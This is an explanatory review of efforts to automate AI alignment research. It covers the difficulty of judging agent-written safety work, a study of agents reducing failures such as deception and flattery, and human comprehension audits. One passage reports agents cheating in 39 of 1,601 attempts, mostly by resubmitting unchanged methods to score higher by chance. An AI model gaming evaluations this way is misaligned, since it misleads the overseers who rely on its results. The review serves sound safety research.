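- Agents make mistakes unlike human ones, so reviewers may not know what to look for.
- Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to repeat each other's errors.
- Agents produce so much research that links between the papers are hard to trace.
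- Some arguments may use ideas that people cannot follow.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. But *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, points out that safety research may lack tasks where researchers can safely learn by trial and error. If an assessment is too optimistic, developers may discover the mistake only after they have deployed a dangerous model.

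Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for this work and find neither sufficient so far. One is to train on an easier task and rely on generalisation. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then design good new ones. But researchers would have to judge the new tests to find out whether the skill had carried over, and they cannot do that reliably. Success at writing essays gives little reassurance about this task, because people can judge essays fairly well.

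The other is scalable oversight, such as splitting the assessment into smaller questions. Some of these would still need difficult judgements, such as how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model apply to a different model, but splitting is useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. However, the answers would be probabilities with correlated errors, and existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine them. In debate, for instance, the claims usually form a chain of deductions, so the judge does not have to work out how much evidence ten overlapping studies provide together.

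The argument identifies a serious way the plan could fail but does not establish how likely that failure is. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful about experimental work because, it argues, much of it resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. This is a good reason to trust reviewers with individual experiments, but a weaker reason to trust them with the overall assessment, where they have to decide what all the experiments together imply about a model unlike any they have tested.

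### Ten alignment failures that agents could measure

Anthropic's August 2026 study is the best evidence so far that agents can do useful safety research. In it, Chen and colleagues gave ten known problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train a small model and received scores on three to five benchmarks. A method failed if it significantly reduced the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

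Anthropic had used such agents in April 2026 to improve weak-to-strong training, where the gains did not always carry over to other tasks. This time the researchers tested for that more thoroughly. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. They were then tested in three further ways:

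- On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten problems.
- The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.
- In conversations with an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better on almost every problem.

The auditor's results are especially informative because the researchers had not used them to choose the methods, whereas they had used the unseen benchmark to pick among the leading methods for the other two tests.

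The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people had up to eight hours but could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the highest of about 150. If 150 equally good methods had random errors in their scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

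Some agents tried to exploit this. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. A benchmark that is accurate on average can therefore still give misleading results when an agent is allowed many attempts.

The study shows that agents can reduce failures that people already know how to measure, and that the improvement can extend beyond the benchmarks used to find it. Getting improvements that extended this far took several benchmarks per problem, because methods developed on only one did not generalize. The study does not show that agents can handle failures nobody has thought to measure, and it provides little evidence about rare ones. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a benchmark of 1,000 conversations has a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

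Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to hard-to-supervise research, citing Bowkis and colleagues. Another version of the study has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Benchmarks scored the agents' work, but people had already done the fuzzy part of the research by deciding which behaviours to measure and whether the benchmarks captured them. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

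### Auditing what people understand

People can make those decisions well only if they understand the research. In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed *comprehension audits*, which test the people responsible for AI-made work instead of the work itself. An independent auditor picks an experiment or a change to a training method and studies it. The auditor then asks the team, at short notice, to explain it in a meeting without using AI to produce the answers.

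At least one person has to understand each important part, including the design, how the code behaves and why the team made its decisions. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can. If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team understands it. Repeated failures can lead the company to withdraw earlier releases.

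The sample sizes are calculated the same way as for checking verdicts. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in 20 would fail, a 99 per cent chance takes 90 audits.

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human reviewers' comments per line of code fell by 64 per cent for code with signs of AI use and by 54 per cent for other code. Comments are only a rough measure of understanding. Reviewers also still formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes without signs of AI use, excluding those from accounts that submitted changes in bulk.

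A team can understand its work well enough to pass an audit and still get its safety assessment wrong, particularly if the auditors share its assumptions. But failing an audit is a good reason not to rely on the team's approval. The audits also depend on auditors who are free to fail a company that pays them or controls their access. No AI company has tried the audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot that would not require the company to stop any work.
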